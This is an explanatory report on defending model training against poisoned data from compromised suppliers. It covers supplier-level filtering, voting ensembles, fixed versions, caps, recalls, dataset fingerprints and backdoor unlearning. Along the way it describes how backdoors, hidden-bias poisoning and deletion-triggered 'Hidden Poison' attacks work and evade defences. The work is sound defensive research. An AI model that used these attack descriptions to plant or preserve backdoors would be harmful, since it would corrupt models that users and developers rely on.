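None of these breaches is a documented case of a legitimate supplier delivering poisoned training data. SolarWinds and Ultralytics distributed malicious software. The reported harm at Mercor is theft. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had altered any public dataset.

Some events described earlier come closer. Material from the Pravda network reached Wikipedia, and Russian propaganda got past TildeOpen's blocklists. But nobody had to break into a supplier, and it is hard to show that any particular article changed a model. There is also no sign that anyone planted the illegal pictures linked from LAION's list to make a model misbehave.

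Mercor and Hugging Face are the only two of these companies that supply training data, and two cases are little evidence of how often intruders alter it. Even if both companies' data proves intact, the true rate could be high. If intruders altered data in 78% of such breaches, there would still be about a 5% chance that two breaches both left the data intact.

Poisoning is also probably missing from the record more often than theft. Lapsus$ had to announce its theft to demand money for the files, whereas someone who poisons a dataset benefits only if nobody knows. The contractors suing Mercor know that criminals may have their personal details, but a customer whose data contains false labels may never find out.

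Malicious software also tends to do things that users can notice and report, such as contacting an unfamiliar server or slowing a computer down. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload. A false diagnosis in a data file contacts no server and runs no program, and its effects appear only after a model has trained on it and somebody has tested the right cases.

On the other hand, poisoning may really be rare. Theft suits most criminals better because stolen data can bring in money within days, while a poisoner has to wait months for a model that may never behave as intended. The SolarWinds intruders had different aims and were more patient. They added harmless test code to Orion in autumn 2019 to see whether it would pass through the build unnoticed, and waited until the following year to add the backdoor.

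## Limiting the damage from a compromised supplier

A developer can't count on spotting poisoned data when it arrives, so it makes sense to limit the harm any one supplier can do. Suppose a developer buys labelled X-rays from 25 hospital groups, and an intruder is changing diagnoses at one of them. All the deliveries have valid signatures, even the altered ones. The signatures are still useful because they show which group supplied each X-ray, and most ways of limiting the damage depend on knowing that.

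### Training with and without each supplier

One false label barely affects a model, but all of a supplier's false labels together may affect it noticeably. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), therefore proposed judging data in groups that share an origin, such as a device or a user account. Their main method requires a small set of trusted data, for example X-rays that the developer's own radiologists have checked:

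1. Sort the untrusted data by supplier.
2. Train one model on all of it, and another on everything except one supplier's data.
3. Test both models on the trusted data.
4. If the model without that supplier does better, discard the supplier's data.
5. Repeat for each of the other suppliers.

For 25 hospital groups, this takes at most 50 training runs. Earlier filters that tested each data point separately needed at least one run per point.

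A second version works without any trusted data. The developer randomly assigns half of each supplier's data to training and half to testing. When judging a supplier, the developer also leaves that supplier's data out of the test, so that its false labels can't make it look useful. Baracaldo and colleagues demonstrated this in a small simulation and left a fuller evaluation to future work. When the compromised source's data stayed in the test set, removing the source from training seemed to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the filter would have kept it. When its data was removed from the test set too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

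They tested the main version on simulated devices that sent data to a simple classifier. With ten honest devices and two compromised ones, the attack cut accuracy by about 20% when there was no filter. The filter began to help once the developer had 120 trusted data points, and with 280 it did almost as well as removing all the poison. The next table comes from a test in which each device contributed 50 data points:

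| Compromised devices | Accuracy without the filter | With the filter | With all poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

There were only two classes, so 50% is no better than guessing. The filter helped a great deal in the middle rows but hurt slightly when only 10% of devices were compromised. It discards a supplier whenever doing so improves accuracy, however slightly, so it probably threw out some honest devices by chance. A developer could avoid this by requiring a minimum improvement. The results also varied with the amount of data. With 100 points per device, the filter stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

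Baracaldo and colleagues considered only attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy. The filter would miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the trusted X-rays don't contain the trigger and the two models would score about the same on them. It could also miss false labels in one rare class unless the developer compares the results for each class.

The method also assumes that suppliers are independent. If two hospital groups deliver the same false diagnoses, leaving out one of them changes little, because the model still learns the errors from the other. The developer could try leaving out two groups at a time, but with 25 groups, that would mean testing 300 pairs.

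### Requiring suppliers to agree

Another approach is to accept an item only if several independent suppliers support it. A developer might accept a maximum dose for a medicine only when three suppliers give the same figure. An intruder at one supplier then can't get a false dose into the training data. The NSA guidance's rule for images and captions on the open web works the same way.

It is difficult to decide which suppliers are independent. If three suppliers copied the dose from the same Wikipedia snapshot, one false edit would produce three matching figures. The developer should trace each figure back through the provenance records and count the original sources. This fails if a supplier rewrites an article without recording where it came from, although shared spelling mistakes or other unusual errors may reveal the copying. Suppliers can also collude, or one attacker can run several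 of them, as with the Pravda network.

No two hospitals have the same X-ray, so the developer has to compare labels instead. It can send each image, without its diagnosis, to radiologists at two other hospital groups and accept the majority's answer. Raff and colleagues point out that using several labellers is already standard practice for improving quality, and that it also makes a malicious labeller's task harder. But it triples the cost of labelling and can't reveal whether an intruder altered the image itself.

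Requiring suppliers to agree works for labels and simple facts but would exclude most ordinary writing, since few sentences appear in more than one place. It would also exclude true information that only one supplier has, such as local news in the Latgalian newspaper archive. Developers usually remove duplicates from web text, so they would have to count matching copies before doing so.

### One vote for each supplier

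A developer can also organise the vote described earlier by supplier instead of by month, training one model on each supplier's data. This adapts *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a defence against attackers who can change a limited number of training examples. The original method hashes each example into one of k groups, trains one model on each group, and takes the most common answer. Adding or removing an example changes only one group, and so at most one vote.

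Sorting by hash would not contain a compromised hospital group, because its thousands of X-rays would end up in every group. Sorting by supplier confines them to a single model. Suppose 17 of the 25 models diagnose a tumour and eight say the patient is healthy. Each compromised supplier can take one vote from the leading answer and give it to the other, which shrinks the lead by two:

| Votes switched by compromised suppliers | Tumour | Healthy |
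|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 |

Four compromised suppliers can't change the answer, but five can. In general, if the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, then c compromised suppliers can't change the result as long as

2c < n₁ − n₂.

The guarantee holds whatever the compromised suppliers deliver, and the developer doesn't have to know which suppliers they are. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the answer is correct, because the vote will be wrong if most of the models trained on clean data make the same mistake.

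The main cost is accuracy, because each model trains on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the original version on three sets of images. The last column shows how many images an attacker could add or remove while at least half of the test images were still certain to get the correct answer:

| Images | Groups | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
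| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting can make up for weak models when the task is easy. With digit data split into 3,000 groups, the individual models were right only about half the time, but their vote was right 93% of the time. On photographs and traffic signs, more groups made both accuracy and protection worse. This trade-off may be unavoidable, since according to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), this kind of voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture about the limits of such defences is true.

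A developer who groups training data by supplier has less control over the size and makeup of each group. A hospital with 300 X-rays produces a poor model that still gets a full vote. The developer can combine several small hospitals into one group, but then an intruder at any of them can control that group's vote. Hospitals also see different patients, so a model trained on data from a children's hospital may do badly on adults. If the groups share labelling software, an attacker who compromises it could still corrupt many votes at once.

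Training 25 models on separate shares of the X-rays need not take much more computing than training one model on all of them, since each X-ray goes to only one model. But the developer has to store all 25 models and run every one of them for each diagnosis.

### Voting with language models

This method doesn't transfer easily to large language models. Twenty-five models could all give the right answer in different words, so each version would get only one vote. Voting on one token at a time doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each token depends on those before it, and an attacker who changes one can affect everything that follows (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*). A language model trained on a single supplier's text would probably also be much worse than one trained on all the suppliers' text.

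Ghitu and Wicker fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on separate parts of a dataset and have the copies vote on the output. They calculate how many examples an attacker would have to change to make the vote produce a particular harmful output. Poison in the original model's pretraining data would still reach every copy.

In one test, researchers divided 50,000 examples of how to use software tools into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. For a typical request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a particular wrong tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But on a single graphics processor, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all 500 models at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

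A supplier that provided 1% of those examples would have provided 500. If the developer assigned examples to groups at random, this supplier's examples would reach about 316 of the 500 groups, more than enough to overturn a typical vote. Sorting the examples by supplier instead would confine them to five groups.

Voting may also help beyond what the guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a dataset of human preferences and compared a single model with a vote among 20 models. In the case where the attack worked best on the single model, voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. Poison on that scale would normally reach all 20 groups, so the guarantee can't explain the improvement. Voting may have helped because each model saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples.

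### Fixed versions and waiting periods

A simpler way to control when a supplier's changes take effect is to pin a dataset, which means using one exact version, identified by its hash, until someone approves another. Pinning protected at least half of LiteLLM's installations from the malicious versions. It doesn't help if the chosen version is already poisoned, and it delays genuine corrections.

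A waiting period gives other people time to discover problems in a new version before the developer uses it. Waiting a week would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM and the first malicious version of Ultralytics, which were online for less than a day. It would not have avoided SolarWinds' malicious updates, which went undiscovered for about nine months.

False labels are harder to notice than malicious programs, and the delay achieves nothing if every customer waits for someone else to look, so the developer should use the waiting period to check the delivery itself. It could ask a known contact at the hospital group how many old diagnoses the group has corrected, then count how many differ between the previous version and the new one. If the group reports 40 corrections and the developer finds 240 changes, someone needs to explain the other 200. This check can't detect false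 diagnoses on X-rays that are new in this delivery, because the developer has no earlier version to compare them with.

### Caps on a supplier's share

A developer might also cap how much of the training data can come from any one supplier. This does little against a simple backdoor, because about 250 documents may be enough however large the dataset is. The table shows what different caps would allow in a dataset of 10 million documents:

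| Cap per supplier | Documents allowed | Room for 250 poisoned documents? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| 1% | 100,000 | Yes |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | Yes |
| 0.001% | 100 | No |

Only the last cap would stop a single compromised supplier from delivering 250 poisoned documents, and filling the dataset under that cap would take at least 100,000 suppliers. An attacker who controlled three of them could still deliver 300 poisoned documents.

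Caps may not protect small classes either. A 1% cap on Dahme's 9,600 vehicle recordings would let a supplier provide 96, twice as many as the 48 mislabelled trucks in that attack. A separate cap for trucks wouldn't help, because trucks mislabelled as cars would count as cars.

Caps are more useful against attacks that depend on the proportion of poisoned data. Draganov and colleagues tested their attack, which gives a model a hidden bias in favor of a chosen person, country or religion, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A supplier capped at 1% of the data would be far below that 40% share. A cap also limits how much data the developer loses if it has to discard everything from one supplier.

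### Finding the affected models

When a supplier reports a break-in, the developer has to find out where the data went. With good provenance records, it can carry out a recall:

1. Ask the supplier which datasets the intruder could have changed, and the earliest possible date.
2. Find every delivery since that date, along with any cropped, translated or tokenised copies.
3. List the models trained on that data.
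4. Add any models built from those models, since the NSA guidance warns that inaccurate data can compromise them too.
5. Withdraw or restrict the affected models and warn their users.

The developer should also look for training data that the affected models generated. Draganov and colleagues made their poisoned dataset by telling a model to favour, for instance, the United Kingdom while it answered ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the country. Models trained on the remaining answers still developed the preference, including models from a different company. The original model was instructed to show the preference, not poisoned, but a poisoned model might pass on a preference in the same way.

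Where records are missing, a dataset fingerprint may help. Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a prototype that the security company released in 2025, reduces a dataset to 400 numbers that someone can compare with another dataset's fingerprint without seeing either dataset. Datasig hashes every item, then uses a technique called MinHash. In its basic form, MinHash applies 400 different hash functions to the items and keeps the smallest result from each. For two datasets A and B, the chance that a given pair of these numbers matches is

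J(A, B) = (items in both datasets) ÷ (items in either dataset).

If 200 of the 400 numbers match, the datasets probably share about half of their combined items. Trail of Bits gives a margin of error of about 5%. In a test on handwritten digits, Datasig estimated the similarity between a full dataset and half of it at 52.5%. The true figure was 50%.

The fingerprint is accurate enough to recognise a large dataset that someone has renamed or merged with another, but it would often miss a small batch. If a supplier recalls 100,000 documents that make up 1% of a developer's training set, about four of the 400 numbers should match, which is enough to reveal the overlap. If the supplier recalls only 2,500, there is about a 90% chance that none of the numbers will match. The fingerprint also cannot reliably distinguish a clean version of a dataset from a poisoned one. If they differ in 250 of 10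 million documents, there is about a 98% chance that all 400 numbers will be the same.

To recall data precisely, the developer needs the hash of every item, or at least of every delivery. Neither method can recognise an edited item. Datasig supported only one family of image datasets at its release, though Trail of Bits planned to add support for Hugging Face.

### Retraining without the poisoned data

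The most reliable way to repair an affected model is to retrain it without the poisoned data, but this works only if the developer removes all of it. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that any remaining poisoned examples can teach the new model the same trigger. If the developer is not sure which X-rays the intruder changed, it should therefore discard everything the hospital group has delivered since the earliest possible date of the break-in.

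Removing only part of a supplier's data can set off an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds poisoned examples along with others that hide their effect. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the examples that hide the poison, perhaps citing a privacy law, and the poison takes effect when the developer retrains the model. A developer who gets a deletion request from a supplier that may be compromised should check who sent it and consider removing all of that supplier's data.

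Retraining a large language model can be expensive. A developer can reduce the cost by saving a checkpoint before adding each new supplier's data, then going back to that checkpoint if the supplier turns out to be compromised. The developer must still repeat all the training done after that checkpoint, and keeping many checkpoints of a large model takes a lot of storage.

### Removing a backdoor from a trained model

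Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of them on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example, which is more than a developer would usually have after a real breach. None of the methods worked against all the types of poisoning they tried. In the paper's latest version, from January 2026, they still conclude that unlearning offers "limited benefit over retraining".

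How well unlearning works depends heavily on the attack. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on an image classifier trained with flipped labels. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. An attacker may also be able to slow unlearning down, since *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned data designed to do so.

Gradient ascent, a common way to remove a backdoor, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model to do worse on the poisoned examples. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains why this can leave a trigger active. Suppose a white square makes a model label any X-ray "healthy". Gradient ascent makes that label less likely but raises the probability of all the others, so the square may start to produce "fracture" instead. A developer who tests only whether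 the square still produces "healthy" will wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. In their tests on text classifiers, this reduced the shift to other wrong answers. But the developer has to know the trigger or be able to reconstruct it, and after a breach they often won't know it.

Developers may be able to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models with up to 8 billion parameters, each with several backdoors. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the others. In one 8-billion-parameter model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on clean text had no such effect, but both training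 runs lasted only 20 steps.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant its own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a similar approach. Its first version, which used gradient ascent, removed the backdoors but also damaged the model's watermark, a hidden signature that identifies the model. A gentler way of unlearning the planted data preserved the watermark.

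It is too early to rely on this approach. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, backdoors that made a model produce a fixed sentence usually survived the removal of other kinds. All the triggers they planted themselves were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have learned only to ignore phrases of that type. Bouger and colleagues also warn that an attacker could design a backdoor to survive this treatment.

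Whichever method the developer uses, it should test the repaired model before releasing it again. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with audits of both the data and the trained model. Their model audits sometimes detected the attack, but worked less well when the hidden preference appeared only after a trigger.
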